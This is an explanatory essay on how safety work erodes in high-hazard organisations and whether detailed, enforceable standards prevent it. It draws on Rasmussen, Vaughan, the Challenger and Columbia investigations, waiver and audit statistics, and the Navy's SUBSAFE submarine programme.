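# Do detailed, enforceable safety standards stop safety work from eroding?

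## Why safety work shrinks when nothing goes wrong

Organisations that run submarines, reactors, spacecraft or chemical plants employ people to look for ways the system could kill someone. These people analyse designs, test parts, inspect finished work, review one another's conclusions and audit the records. Here, *safety activity* means this work and the staff who do it. It costs money every year, and when it succeeds there is no visible result, because the accident never happened. *Erosion* happens when the amount or quality of safety activity falls gradually without anyone deciding on the overall decline. One office loses a post, another drops a monthly report, and two committees merge, with a sensible reason for each change.

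A common proposal for slowing the erosion of safety work is to put the work in a binding written standard. If a standard lists the tasks, people can see when one is dropped, and someone with the power to refuse can do so. Two of the best-known researchers on accidents give reasons to doubt this proposal. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, argued that people practically never follow written rules to the letter, and that prescribing conduct from the top down suits only a stable world. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *System Effects*, describes NASA staff who followed the rules before losing a spacecraft, and who took comfort from having followed them. By contrast, the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) suggested that NASA might have coped with its crowded flight schedule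 if it had kept the "exactingly thorough procedures" of the Apollo programme.

### Detail and enforceability

Some of this disagreement comes from treating detail and enforceability as a single property, strictness, though a standard can have either without the other. A *detailed* standard specifies the tasks, who does them and when, and what record each task leaves. A standard is *enforceable* when someone outside the project can check compliance and penalize violations, for example by refusing a certificate or levying a fine.

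| | Enforceable | Not enforceable in practice |
|---|---|---|
| **Detailed** | A building code fixes the width of an escape stair, and an inspector can withhold the occupancy permit. | Under NASA's reporting rules, project offices had to tell programme managers about any formal bar to launching; the booster office did not. |
| **Brief** | Under US law, employers must keep workplaces free of recognised deadly hazards, and inspectors can have them fined. | After Challenger, NASA vowed that safety would come before schedule. |

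The reporting rule was a numbered paragraph in a NASA requirements document. The Rogers Commission found that in 1985 the booster office at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama told nobody outside Marshall that it had imposed a bar on launches. The rule's precision didn't help, because no one was in a position to notice the breach.

The general duty clause for American employers is one sentence long. Rasmussen, citing work by Baram, says it substantially improved the regulator's ability to protect workers, because agencies needed six to ten years to write adequate detailed rules and technology kept changing in the meantime. He also reports public concern that such a clause leaves too much to companies, and says agencies typically responded by requiring companies to document how they comply. NASA's vow had no such backing. According to Vaughan, agency leaders repeated it at press conferences,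 but within some years budget cuts had again reduced the safety staff.

A *goal-based* (or performance-based) *standard*, such as the general duty clause, states the required result and leaves the method to the operator. Operators working under goal-based rules often have to produce a *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Guidance* is official advice on how to meet a rule, and is not itself binding, even when it runs to hundreds of pages.

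Detailed, binding standards also allow projects to skip some requirements. *Tailoring* means choosing which parts of a standard apply to a given project. A *waiver* is a recorded permission not to meet a requirement. Waivers play a large part in the Challenger story.

### Rasmussen's drift towards the boundary

Rasmussen worked for decades at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory. He began with control systems for hazardous plants, but accident records repeatedly showed causes outside the hardware, so he went on to study operators, then managers, and finally regulators and the law.

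Rasmussen's 1997 model starts from the fact that no instruction settles every detail of a job. People therefore choose among many ways of doing it and keep trying small variations, which he compared to the Brownian motion of gas molecules. Three boundaries limit their choice. The organisation fails financially if it crosses the economic boundary, and staff cannot keep up if they cross the workload boundary. People may lose control of the hazard if they cross the safety boundary, which he called the boundary of functionally acceptable performance.

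Random variations in how people work would cancel out if nothing pushed them in one direction, but workers discover which variants take less effort, and managers press for the ones that cost less. Saving effort moves the work away from the workload boundary, and saving money moves it away from the economic one. Rasmussen concluded that the work is therefore very likely to migrate systematically towards the safety boundary. In the model, this can happen without anyone being reckless. If the work crosses that boundary irreversibly, an accident may follow.

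Rasmussen argues that people do not notice they are nearing the safety boundary because redundant defences hide neglect. Designers of dangerous systems install several independent defences so that any one can fail without harm. Someone who skips a check sees no consequence because the other defences hold, but that person's safety margin depends on what colleagues in other departments have skipped. Rasmussen therefore expected such defences to "degenerate systematically through time" wherever cost pressure dominates.

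He illustrated this with the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. His diagram of the causes includes vessel design, cargo, passenger numbers, harbour berths, standing orders and crew working patterns. People in different places had each tried to save a little time or money, and none of them could see how their decisions combined.

The model concerns work in general, and applying it to safety activity takes a small extra step: inspections and reviews are also work, they also cost money and effort, and their product is harder to see than most. With that step taken, several predictions follow:

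- Added safety margin tends to get used up, because people adapt to it.
- Safety campaigns hold the line only while someone keeps pushing.
- After an accident investigators will easily find a broken rule, since ordinary practice departs from the rules everywhere. (Civil servants who want to strike can do so by working exactly to rule.)
- Removing the one act that triggered an accident leaves the prepared situation in place for another trigger.

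Rasmussen's remedy was to identify the boundaries of safe operation explicitly and make them visible to the people working near them. He thought detailed prescriptions were unsuited to fast-changing industries.

Still, a list of required checks, with a record of each, is one way to make a boundary visible, and it is compatible with his argument.

### Vaughan and the Challenger launch

The Space Shuttle launched with two solid-fuel boosters, which the contractor Morton Thiokol built in segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments, the second as a backup to the first. On 28 January 1986, the seals in one joint failed, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven crew members.

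The Rogers Commission traced the problem to almost a decade earlier. Neither Thiokol nor NASA had expected hot gas to touch the rings. After the second Shuttle flight, in November 1981, inspectors found a ring burned to a depth of 0.053 inches. By December 1982 Marshall's managers had accepted that the backup ring might not seal once pressure bent the joint. A programme rule required such systems to survive a single failure, and the joint could no longer be relied on to do so. NASA headquarters approved a waiver in March 1983, and the flights continued.

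Damage turned up again in February 1984. Thiokol calculated that gas could burn away at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and showed in the laboratory that a ring missing 0.095 inches still sealed. NASA kept flying with that margin of 0.005 inches. In June 1985, engineers opened a nozzle joint from an April flight and found that 0.171 inches of the first ring had burned away. That ring had never sealed, and gas had reached the second. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, placed a launch constraint on later flights, a formal bar to launching until someone solved the problem or justified flying with it. He waived it for every later flight, including Challenger's last.

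In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, first published in 1996, Vaughan (2015) called this process the *normalization of deviance*. Insiders repeatedly see evidence that something is wrong, and each time they interpret it as acceptable. The first such decision becomes a precedent for the next. *System Effects*, also by Vaughan, explains why people who saw the evidence as it arrived were not alarmed. A flight with a damaged O-ring might be followed by one with no damage, which suggested that the latest fix had worked. Engineers thought some incidents were so odd that they were unlikely to recur, and came to see others as normal operation because they happened so often.

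Two features of NASA kept the process going. The first, which Vaughan calls the "culture of production", was the mixture of schedule, cost and engineering demands under which the agency worked. Managers grounded the Shuttle for clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct, but they would not stop for a long analysis of an ambiguous problem that the vehicle seemed to tolerate. The second, which she calls "structural secrecy", was that the people responsible for oversight depended on the project's own analysis. Nobody hid the O-ring problem, which went through a four-tier review before launch, but the reviewers at each tier built on the conclusions of the tier below.

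NASA's safety work on the Space Shuttle shrank in the years before the Challenger accident. NASA declared the Shuttle operational in 1982, after four test flights, and the Rogers Commission thought that managers then expected routine flights to need less safety work. At headquarters, the chief engineer had overall responsibility for safety and a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of his time on the Shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth. A crew safety panel that had met 24 times between 1974 and 1978 lapsed when its chairman retired. In 1983 the programme cut its reporting requirements so far that nobody had to report flight-safety problems or trends to its own managers. The official who proposed the change later said that the old requirements were not productive for the operational phase. Technicians at the launch site also stopped inspecting the O-rings.

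It is unclear whether these cuts caused the accident. One NASA inspector told the Los Angeles Times (1986) that he was the only one left of five ranking inspectors who had shared his auditing role, but the newspaper noted that no evidence linked the inspection cuts to the explosion. The Commission went further, holding that a working safety office could have prevented the accident. Its best evidence is a trend in O-ring trouble that nobody plotted. The joints between segments had one case in the first nine flights, but from the tenth flight onwards more than half the missions had at least one.

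After the accident, NASA hired more safety staff, then later cut their numbers. Vaughan observes that each safe return strengthened the belief that the Shuttle was an operational vehicle, which made the new cuts look legitimate. She doubts that forgetfulness explains much of this. Congress and the White House set the budget, and they kept applying the same pressure long after the accident.

### Where the two accounts part

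Rasmussen and Vaughan both blame production pressure, and neither explanation requires anyone to act in bad faith. In Rasmussen's model, the written rule stays the same while practice moves away from it. Vaughan instead describes people changing the accepted limit along with practice, through meetings and signatures, so that they remain in compliance throughout.

The aviation consultancy Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* reproduces a passage in which Vaughan recalls setting out to test whether the launch was a case of misconduct. She picked the three most controversial rule violations in the Rogers Commission's report and found, to her surprise, that all three were "completely in accordance with NASA rules". But the Commission did identify a requirement on reporting launch constraints that the booster office failed to meet, so Challenger probably involved both drift within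 the rules and drift that broke them.

An auditor who compares the work with the current rule will catch the drift that Rasmussen described, but would have passed much of what NASA did with the O-rings. To catch the kind Vaughan described, the auditor has to compare today's accepted limit with the original one. NASA's detailed rules helped with that comparison because they produced a waiver, a launch constraint and a dated list of critical parts, from which the Commission could reconstruct each step. But the rules did not stop the flights, and the manager who imposed the launch constraint could also lift it.

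### What a clean record can show

In both accounts the years before the accident look fine, but that is weak evidence that the systems were safe. Suppose a system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident each year, and the years are independent. The chance of getting through *n* system-years with no accident is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, where *p* is the yearly chance of an accident. For 100 system-years, such as ten reactors running for ten years, the chance of a clean record is 0.999<sup>100</sup>, or about 90%.

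Now suppose that cuts in safety work double the accident rate. The chance of a clean record is still 0.998<sup>100</sup>, or about 82%. Even a tenfold increase would leave a 37% chance of no accidents.

A manager who initially thought it equally likely that the cuts had doubled the risk or done no harm would still put the probability of doubled risk at about 48% after 100 system-years without an accident. Ruling out the doubled rate at the usual 95% level would take about 1,500 accident-free system-years, or 150 years for the ten reactors. An accident would not settle the matter either, since exactly one accident in 100 system-years is only 1.8 times as likely at the doubled rate as at the original one.

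According to the Los Angeles Times (1996), a consulting firm put the risk of losing a Shuttle at one in 76 per flight after Challenger, and at one in 146 in 1995, after safety reforms. NASA had flown the Shuttle 24 times without a loss before Challenger. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row is 73% at the higher risk and 85% at the lower, so NASA could not have told from a record of that length which risk it faced.

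The calculation also overstates how much an accident-free record shows, because it assumes that the system stays the same. Rasmussen and Svedung (2000), in *Proactive Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*, argue that hazards and the means of controlling them now change too often for risk management to rely on responses to past accidents. Many of the accident-free years in a long record may therefore come from before the system changed.

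Near misses, such as the damaged O-rings, are far more common than accidents and give earlier warning, but only if someone inspects the part, reports the damage and plots the trend. These tasks are themselves safety work, so erosion can remove the warning before it removes the protection. NASA had cut back the inspections and the reports, and nobody plotted the trend.

Rasmussen thought that designers cannot learn from experience how to prevent very rare accidents, so they have to rely on predictive models and regular checks that each separate defence works as well as the model assumes. Those checks happen every year, whether or not anything goes wrong, and people can count them. Cuts in safety work rarely show in the outcomes until it is too late, so people have to look for them in posts, inspections, tests and reports. Quality is harder to measure than quantity, and NASA's four-tier review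 took place as scheduled while its conclusions got worse. But some of the decline was documented well before the Challenger accident in January 1986. In 1984 and 1985, the distribution lists for Marshall's monthly problem reports included no managers at the level that ran the Shuttle programme.

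## How a detailed requirement makes a cut visible

Detailed standards routinely produce records that investigators can check. The Rogers Commission, for example, could tell which managers had not received Marshall's problem reports because Marshall had kept the distribution lists. If NASA had merely told Marshall to keep people informed, the Commission would have had to rely on people's memories.

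### From a task to an audit entry

Suppose a standard requires a safety engineer to write a hazard analysis for every subsystem before the design review and file it under the subsystem's number. A hazard analysis lists the ways equipment could hurt someone and what prevents each one. The project then loses part of its budget, and nobody analyses the hydraulic pumps. If the standard works as intended, the omission becomes visible in six steps, each of which can fail.

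| Step | What breaks it |
|---|---|
| The standard names the task. | The authors left the task out, or worded it so loosely that a cheaper one will do. |
| The task has to leave a record, here a signed document. | People can fill in the form without doing the work. |
| Someone preparing the design review finds the pumps' file empty. | Nobody has a list of the files that ought to exist, or the review can go ahead without them. |
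| The project asks for a waiver and gives its reasons. | There is an easier way out, such as relabelling the pumps as part of another subsystem. |
| A named person grants or refuses the waiver. | That person also answers for the project's budget, or so many people sign that none of them feels responsible. |
| The waiver goes into a register, where an auditor can count it and compare the total with last year's. | The register is too large or clumsy to search, or no auditor comes. |

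A failure late in this chain does less harm than an early one. Even if nobody reads the register, an investigator can find the waiver years later, as the Rogers Commission did with the O-rings, but there will be no waiver to find if the standard never included the task.

A detailed requirement can also deter a cut before any auditor arrives. A manager who knows that dropping an analysis requires a written reason signed by someone else may decide to save the money elsewhere.

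### Forty hazard analyses

Now suppose the project has 40 subsystems, so the standard requires 40 analyses, and a budget cut leads the project to drop four of them. An auditor has time to open 10 of the 40 files and picks them at random. There are C(40,10) ways to choose 10 files from 40, and C(36,10) of them avoid all four gaps. The chance of finding at least one gap is therefore

1 − C(36,10)/C(40,10) = 1 − (30 × 29 × 28 × 27)/(40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 70%.

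One empty file is enough, because it gives the auditor a reason to open the other 30. The chance depends on how many analyses are missing and how many files the auditor opens:

| Analyses dropped | 5 files opened | 10 files opened | 20 files opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 25% | 50% |
| 2 | 24% | 44% | 76% |
| 4 | 43% | 70% | 95% |

A sample of 10 will usually miss a single dropped analysis. But erosion is slow, so the auditor has more than one chance to catch it. If the four gaps are still there a year later and the auditor draws a fresh sample of 10, the chance of missing all four both times is about 9%. An auditor who also has an index of the analyses can count 36 entries where there should be 40, and use the sample to check that the listed documents exist and aren't empty.

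If the rule is only "hazards shall be identified", the same cut produces a report covering the hazards of 36 subsystems. The report looks complete because nothing specifies how many subsystems it should cover. An auditor might notice that the pumps are missing, but only if they knew the design well enough to think of them. The project team could then reply that it had considered the pumps and found nothing worth reporting. The chance of detection can't be calculated because it depends on who the auditor is.

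NASA's guidance for the Shuttle was similarly loose. After the agency lost a second Shuttle, Columbia, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) noted that NASA's only guidance on hazard analysis was a list of tools, and that engineers analysed hazards inconsistently from one system to the next. By 2001 the programme had also stopped requiring Boeing, which did the analyses, to consider hazards across the whole vehicle, though Boeing still analysed each subsystem. After that, every required analysis could be complete without anyone having studied how one part of the Shuttle might damage another.

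### What a count can miss

Suppose the project had instead kept all 40 analyses and given each one 10% fewer hours. If the analyses take about the same time, this saves as many hours as dropping four, but the auditor who opens 10 files still finds 10 documents. A manager who expects an audit may well prefer this cut, so a detailed standard could shift erosion from the quantity of safety work to its quality. The standard can partly limit this by specifying contents as well as titles, such as a test result or a second engineer's review. Catching the remaining cuts requires someone competent to read the analyses.

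The people closest to the work may not check it well against a written standard. The US Defense Department's Inspector General examined the upkeep of a fleet of fighter jets in *Audit of Navy and Marine Corps Actions to Address Corrosion on F/A-18C-G* (2021). Maintenance crews did not always inspect for corrosion to the Navy's standards. The officials who oversaw them had the same standards as the outside auditors but did not always find and correct the substandard work.

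Records that count inspections accurately can also be nearly useless for learning what the inspectors found. Between October 2000 and March 2003, inspectors at the Kennedy Space Center, where NASA prepared and launched the Shuttle, carried out 141,127 inspections in which they could have rejected the work. They recorded 20 rejections, a rate of 0.014%. The Columbia Board considered this statistically improbable, and the technicians and inspectors it interviewed did not believe it either. Managers had been telling inspectors to help contractors fix faults instead of rejecting the work, and faults fixed this way left no record.

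The same investigation also found omissions that were visible in the work documents for Columbia. A team of 445 engineers and quality staff checked about 16,500 of these documents, which had already been through at least three layers of review, and listed 310 cases in which work steps were still open. The Board did not think that the faults in inspection or paperwork had contributed to the accident, but it warned that the weak inspections could contribute to a future one.

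An auditor also has to know which list to count against. If the project gets the standard changed so that it requires only 36 analyses, the count is complete again. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Unplanned Depot Repairs on the Rise, but USAF Metric Undercounts Delays* gives an example from scheduling. In fiscal 2024, 73% of the aircraft in US Air Force repair depots were late against their original target dates, but only 34% were late against the revised dates, which the service uses to judge its depots. Officials defended the revised dates by saying that depots should not be blamed for unplanned work. That makes the revised dates fair for assessing a depot manager, but they don't reliably show whether delays are growing. If someone changes the list without saying so (a *silent revision*), the count can stay complete indefinitely unless an outsider has kept the old version.

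### Foam on Columbia

Columbia lifted off on 16 January 2003. About 82 seconds later, a piece of insulating foam came off the external fuel tank and broke a hole in the front edge of the left wing. The crew flew their 16-day mission. On 1 February, as they re-entered the atmosphere, hot air entered through the hole and melted the wing's aluminium structure. The shuttle broke up, killing all seven astronauts.

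NASA's specification for the Shuttle had detailed requirements against shedding debris. One numbered paragraph required designers to prevent any shedding of ice or debris that would endanger the crew or the vehicle. Another read, "No debris shall emanate from the critical zone of the External Tank". The only exception was normal wear of the tank's surface from heating. The specification for the orbiter's heat shield assumed impacts of less than 0.006 foot-pounds, roughly the energy of a US cent dropped from one foot.

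Checking a requirement like this takes little engineering judgement, because someone only has to look for missing foam. NASA had evidence that the requirement was being broken from the first flight in 1981, after which technicians replaced more than 300 heat-shield tiles. Engineers said they would have struggled to clear Columbia to fly if they had known about the debris in advance. Foam came off on 65 of the 79 missions for which there were pictures.

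The largest pieces of foam came from the bipod ramp, a wedge shaped by hand where the orbiter's nose attached to the tank. The left-hand ramp had lost foam at least six times before Columbia's last flight. NASA had a category for serious problems, the In-Flight Anomaly, which required a named office to fix the problem before the next launch or show that it was harmless.

| Launch | What NASA recorded | What followed |
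|---|---|---|
| June 1983 | An anomaly | Technicians repaired the orbiter's tiles, and managers closed the case. The readiness papers said nothing about correcting the cause. |
| January 1990 | An anomaly | Engineers made small holes in the nearby foam to let trapped gas escape. |
| June 1992 | Two anomalies, at different offices | One office called the damage an accepted risk. The other said that the foam loss was not a safety issue. |
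| October 1992 | Nothing | Nobody noticed until the Board ordered a review of old pictures in 2003. |
| March 1994 | Nothing | Nobody noticed this one until 2003 either. |
| October 2002 | An "action", a lower category | The deadline for an answer slipped until after Columbia's flight. |

In October 2002 the foam hit one of the boosters and gouged its insulation. NASA's photographic analysts recommended declaring an anomaly, as the agency had done for every earlier bipod loss it knew about. The programme's managers instead assigned the tank office an action to find the cause and propose a remedy by 5 December, after the next Shuttle's planned launch on 10 November. The Board thought the schedule had influenced the managers, because a long delay would have kept a space station crew in orbit past its 180-day limit and postponed the launch of a new station module.

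NASA's rules required participants in a readiness review to discuss open anomalies but not open actions. Because the label had changed, nobody had to mention the foam at Columbia's review, and nobody did. NASA also entered foam strikes in its problem database only if managers had declared them anomalies, so anyone who searched the database for a trend would have found too few cases.

The foam did come up on 31 October, at the readiness review for the November flight. The tank office argued that it was safe to fly, partly on the false ground that the ramp's design had not changed. Headquarters' safety office estimated a 99% chance that the same area would not shed foam. It had counted only the 61 flights since the previous loss it knew of, leaving out the three earlier losses. It had also assumed that the right-hand ramp, which had never been seen to lose foam, was as likely to shed it as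 the left. The calculation seems to have been one loss in 61 flights with two ramps each, or 1 in 122. The Board looked at the left-hand ramp alone, on all the flights with usable pictures, including Columbia's last, and found seven losses in 72 flights, about one in ten.

Participants at the meeting decided to call foam loss an accepted risk. Nobody updated Hazard Report 37, NASA's written analysis of the danger from debris. NASA's procedures required a new hazard analysis when engineers changed a design, but not when something went wrong in flight.

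The Board recognised the same normalization of deviance that had preceded the loss of Challenger. Booster engineers had written increasingly worried memos about the O-rings, but the Board found nothing comparable for foam. It thought that a stricter label in October 2002 might have led managers to react differently to the strike on Columbia, or not to launch at all, though it did not claim that the label would certainly have saved the crew.

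### Three thousand waivers

NASA kept a Critical Items List of Shuttle components, ranked by what would happen if they failed. When Columbia flew, the list had 5,396 entries. By the Board's definition, a failure of any one of 4,222 of them would mean the loss of the orbiter and its crew. NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of these 4,222 entries, about 77%, and more than 36% of the waivers (over 1,160) had gone ten years without a review.

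The total alone does not prove that NASA was lax, because NASA granted a waiver whenever it could not redesign or replace a component on the list, and a spacecraft inevitably has many parts that engineers cannot duplicate. Nobody hid the waivers either, since the Board could count them. But when three-quarters of the most dangerous components have a waiver, one more hardly stands out, as it would have raised the total by 0.03%. The Board concluded that a list of this size could not be managed easily, and found that only expert users could search the waiver section of NASA's database effectively.

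A better measure of erosion is the number of waivers that nobody has reviewed since they were granted. If a waiver has gone ten years without review, the judgement behind it doesn't reflect the flights made in that time. The number of refusals would be informative too, because an approval means little if the signatory never refuses. A 1988 review of the Shuttle's risk management, published after Challenger, had already criticised NASA's waiver decisions as subjective. According to the review, NASA had few consistent criteria for granting or refusing waivers, and the written reasons for keeping a risky component leaned towards proving it safe, sometimes despite significant evidence that it wasn't.

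### Who was there to read the records

The entire Shuttle workforce, including contractors, fell from 30,091 in 1993 to 17,462 in 2002, and the number of NASA employees in it fell from 3,781 to 1,718. The Board said that safety staff had also fallen dramatically, but job titles made the shortage hard to see. Some people held two safety posts and at least one held three, so an auditor who counted filled posts would have overestimated the number of people.

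Inspections were easier to count, because NASA's requirements listed them one by one. Marshall's government inspection points fell from 49,000 in 1990 to 13,700 in 2002, and its contractors' inspections from 821,000 to 461,000. Kennedy cut its government inspections by more than 80%. NASA made these cuts on purpose, and people objected at the time. In 1995 José Garcia, a senior engineer at Kennedy, wrote to President Clinton about plans to stop having separate government and contractor teams check each other's work. He called them the biggest threat to crew safety since the Challenger disaster. NASA still moved Shuttle operations to a single contractor. The inspection figures are good evidence that a detailed requirement makes a cut visible but does not necessarily prevent it.

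NASA's safety offices were badly placed to object. Most of their funding came from the Shuttle programme, which in effect bought their services, so its budget affected how much safety work it got. The head of the Shuttle safety division at the Johnson Space Center also worked for the programme and represented headquarters. Before each launch he organised a review of safety preparations, which required him to assess his own activities independently. The programme manager, who was responsible for the Shuttle's overall safety, had one person on the programme's safety staff.

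All the responsible managers signed at the end of the final readiness review. The Board thought this left no one accountable, because everyone had agreed. During Columbia's flight, the safety staff who attended meetings about the foam strike said very little.

By 2003, NASA had a numbered requirement, pictures of the breaches, a procedure for anomalies and a register of waivers. The records contained ample warning, but nobody outside the programme had both the duty to act on them and the power to stop a flight. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said Board member Stephen Turcotte in a report by the journalist Graham Warwick. The Board recommended that NASA set up an independent *technical authority*, an office responsible for the technical requirements and the only one allowed to waive them. Headquarters would fund the office directly, and it would not be responsible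 for cost or schedule. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly, which the programme's own managers had decided for the foam in October 2002.

Rewriting the requirements does not by itself provide such a reader. In July 2020 a fire spread through 11 of the 14 decks of the amphibious assault ship USS Bonhomme Richard, and the US Navy retired the ship 17 years early. The Navy then rewrote its manual on preventing fires during maintenance and revised the safety requirements in its repair contracts. The changes helped, according to Marine Corps Times' *Navy needs to improve fire safety enforcement on ships, watchdog warns* (2025), but more than five years after the fire a watchdog was still asking the Navy to enforce its rules better.

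## How enforcement keeps a requirement in force

The US Navy struggled to enforce its fire rules after Bonhomme Richard, but since 1963 it has run SUBSAFE, a much stricter programme for keeping water out of its submarines. Columbia's investigators presented SUBSAFE as a model for NASA. The Navy created it after losing a submarine that had gone to sea even though inspectors had found signs of the fault that probably sank it.

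### The joints on USS Thresher

USS Thresher, a nuclear submarine, had about 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints that had to withstand full sea pressure when she dived. During her last stay in a shipyard, inspectors tested 145 of them with ultrasound, then a new technique, on a "not-to-delay" basis, meaning the tests could not hold up the ship. About 14% of those joints were substandard, which suggests that more than 400 of the 3,000 were. The Navy let her sail anyway. On 10 April 1963, she sank during a deep test dive about 200 miles off the north-eastern United States, killing all 129 people aboard.

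The exact cause is unknown. Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, told the House Science Committee that the Navy's best guess was that at least one joint failed and flooded the engine room, and salt spray then shorted electrical equipment, which shut down the reactor. Ice probably blocked the pipes that should have blown air into the ballast tanks to bring the submarine up. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson (2016), in *Engineering a Safer World*, adds that investigators found records of work on the submarine incomplete or missing. Where inspectors did record bad joints, nobody was required to act on the result.

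The Navy set up SUBSAFE 54 days after the loss and issued its requirements that December. It changed them 37 times over the next 11 years, then collected them in a manual in 1974.

### From boundary to certificate

SUBSAFE aims to keep the submarine watertight and to make sure it can recover if water gets in. The Navy identifies the structures and systems that matter for either aim in "boundary books", and the programme's rules apply only to those. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor.

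Every job inside the boundary must produce *objective quality evidence*, a statement of fact about the work that someone else can verify, such as a weld record, a pressure-test result or a signed form. If the record is missing, the work does not count, however good it was. According to Leveson, the programme does not accept estimates of the probability of failure, because usually nobody can verify them. It would not have accepted the NASA safety office's estimate that the foam had a 99% chance of staying in place.

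NASA (2002), in an interim report on an exchange in which its staff studied the Navy's methods, summed up the Navy's rule as "no certification, no submarine". Before a new submarine goes to sea, and again after each major overhaul, the programme manager uses a checklist to collect the evidence and presents it to a senior official, who decides whether to certify the submarine for sea trials. A second review follows the trials, before the submarine may operate without restrictions.

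Under SUBSAFE, a gap in the records holds up the submarine, whereas silence about the foam did not delay Columbia. When someone drops a task, the delay therefore becomes a problem for the programme manager, who is under pressure to deliver on time and so has a strong reason to fill the gap.

A submarine can also lose its certification. Anyone who opens up a certified system must follow a procedure called re-entry control, in which the people who authorise, do and test the work all sign for it. Crews and shipyards must repeat certain inspections and tests on a fixed schedule. If they miss one, the Navy can forbid the submarine to submerge unless headquarters grants a waiver.

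### Three offices that can each say no

The Naval Sea Systems Command, which buys and maintains the Navy's ships, divides responsibility for SUBSAFE among three offices. The programme manager is responsible for cost, schedule and quality. The technical authority sets the technical requirements and approves designs, and the programme manager may choose only from those approved designs. The safety office runs SUBSAFE and audits the organisations that do the work.

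A programme manager who wants to tailor or waive a requirement has to ask the other two offices. They rarely agree for a new submarine, but they are more flexible about one already in service. They may accept a fault if the submarine stays above a certain depth until the fault is fixed.

Sullivan, whose office was the technical authority, told the committee that representatives of all three attend when the programme manager presents the evidence, and that any of them can stop the process until someone resolves the problem. SUBSAFE collects many signatures, as NASA's readiness reviews did, but its three main signatories have different jobs, and two of them are not responsible for the schedule.

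The separation was less complete near the top. In 2002 one admiral, Phil Davis, was in charge of buying new submarines and also headed the directorate that contained the safety office, so he oversaw both the people under pressure to deliver submarines and the people who audited them. He also made the final decision on certifying new submarines. The technical authority answered to a different admiral.

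The technical authority had also given shipyards and the Navy's supervisors there some power to accept faults within set limits, partly to cope with staff cuts at headquarters. This loosened central control, but NASA found that the Navy clearly documented each delegation. An auditor could therefore see how much authority had been delegated.

### Auditing ships, shipyards and headquarters

Before sea trials, a team from headquarters samples the records of all the SUBSAFE work on a submarine and inspects some of the installed equipment. After a major overhaul, the team also picks at least three critical components for a "vertical" audit. For each one, the auditors ask who installed it, who inspected it, whether those people had the right training, who witnessed the tests and where the metal came from. This partly solves the problem of hazard analyses that exist on paper but contain little work,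 because an auditor who follows one valve back to its raw material will probably notice a form that someone filled in without doing the test.

A second kind of audit looks at organisations. Auditors visit shipyards, engineering offices, the fleet and the command's headquarters to check whether their procedures meet the requirements and whether staff follow them. According to Leveson, a typical team has 20 to 30 members, about 80% of them from other SUBSAFE facilities. Each finding must cite a clear violation of a requirement or be labelled an "operational improvement". Auditors can follow this rule only because the standard is detailed.

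If a maintenance period lasts less than six months, the shipyard's quality staff and the fleet, not headquarters, audit the work. Headquarters sees how well they do this only when it next audits the shipyard.

The Navy also reminds people why the rules exist. Every year, headquarters staff who work on submarines watch a video about Thresher and listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing, and the trainers tell them that people were dying as it happened. The Navy also teaches the Challenger accident, though NASA had no formal training built around it when its team visited the Navy in 2002.

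### The record before and after 1963

Sullivan counts 16 submarines the Navy lost outside combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. Leveson counts 15, including Squalus, which the Navy raised and put back into service, and Thresher. Over the next 40 years the Navy lost one, USS Scorpion, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard. Scorpion was not SUBSAFE certified, so the Navy can say it has never lost a certified submarine.

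Scorpion was due for a major overhaul in 1967, when the Navy was looking for ways to return submarines to sea faster. The Chief of Naval Operations, the Navy's most senior officer, allowed a shorter overhaul and put off the SUBSAFE inspections. Scorpion therefore went without the new valve controls and emergency blow system that the Navy had judged necessary after Thresher. SUBSAFE's quality requirements had added to the pressure to shorten overhauls by making parts such as seawater piping scarce.

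A later study of the wreckage suggested that one of Scorpion's own torpedoes had exploded inside her. Sullivan also said the evidence pointed to causes SUBSAFE would not have addressed. If that is right, the loss is weak evidence of how dangerous it is to skip certification. But it shows that a senior enough officer could send an uncertified submarine to sea four years after Thresher.

The drop from 16 losses to one is too large to put down to luck. If the yearly risk had never changed, each of the 17 losses would have had a 48 in 88 chance of falling in the first 48 years. The chance of at least 16 of them doing so is

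17 × (48/88)<sup>16</sup> × (40/88) + (48/88)<sup>17</sup> ≈ 0.05%.

That calculation includes losses from a time when submarines were very different. Leveson's list has only three between the end of the Second World War and SUBSAFE: Cochino in 1949, Stickleback in 1958 and Thresher. One of these, Thresher, was bound to fall just before the dividing line, because her loss is the reason the Navy started SUBSAFE when it did. Leaving out the older losses, and then Thresher, makes the evidence much weaker:

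| Earlier period | Losses before SUBSAFE | Losses from 1963 to 2003 | Chance of a split at least this uneven if the risk never changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1915–1963 | 16 in 48 years | 1 in 40 years | 0.05% |
| 1945–1963 | 3 in 18 years | 1 in 40 years | 9% |
| 1945–1963, without Thresher | 2 in 18 years | 1 in 40 years | 23% |

These figures count years, not submarines, and the fleet's size changed a great deal. They still show that the long record mostly proves that submarines became safer at some point in the twentieth century. The record since 1945 fits the claim that SUBSAFE helped but cannot establish it.

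Better technology is an obvious alternative explanation. Thresher was the first nuclear submarine the Navy lost, so all the submarines lost before it were conventional. Some of SUBSAFE's benefits may also have come from new hardware. After Thresher, the Navy began welding smaller pipes that it had previously brazed and redesigned the emergency blow system to work seven times faster. Those changes would have kept protecting crews even if every later audit had been useless.

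There is also no comparison group, because the Navy applied SUBSAFE across its submarine force. The published accounts all rely heavily on the Navy. Sullivan described a programme he helped to run, Navy staff checked NASA's report and supplied some of its wording, and Leveson thanks two naval officers among the people who informed her.

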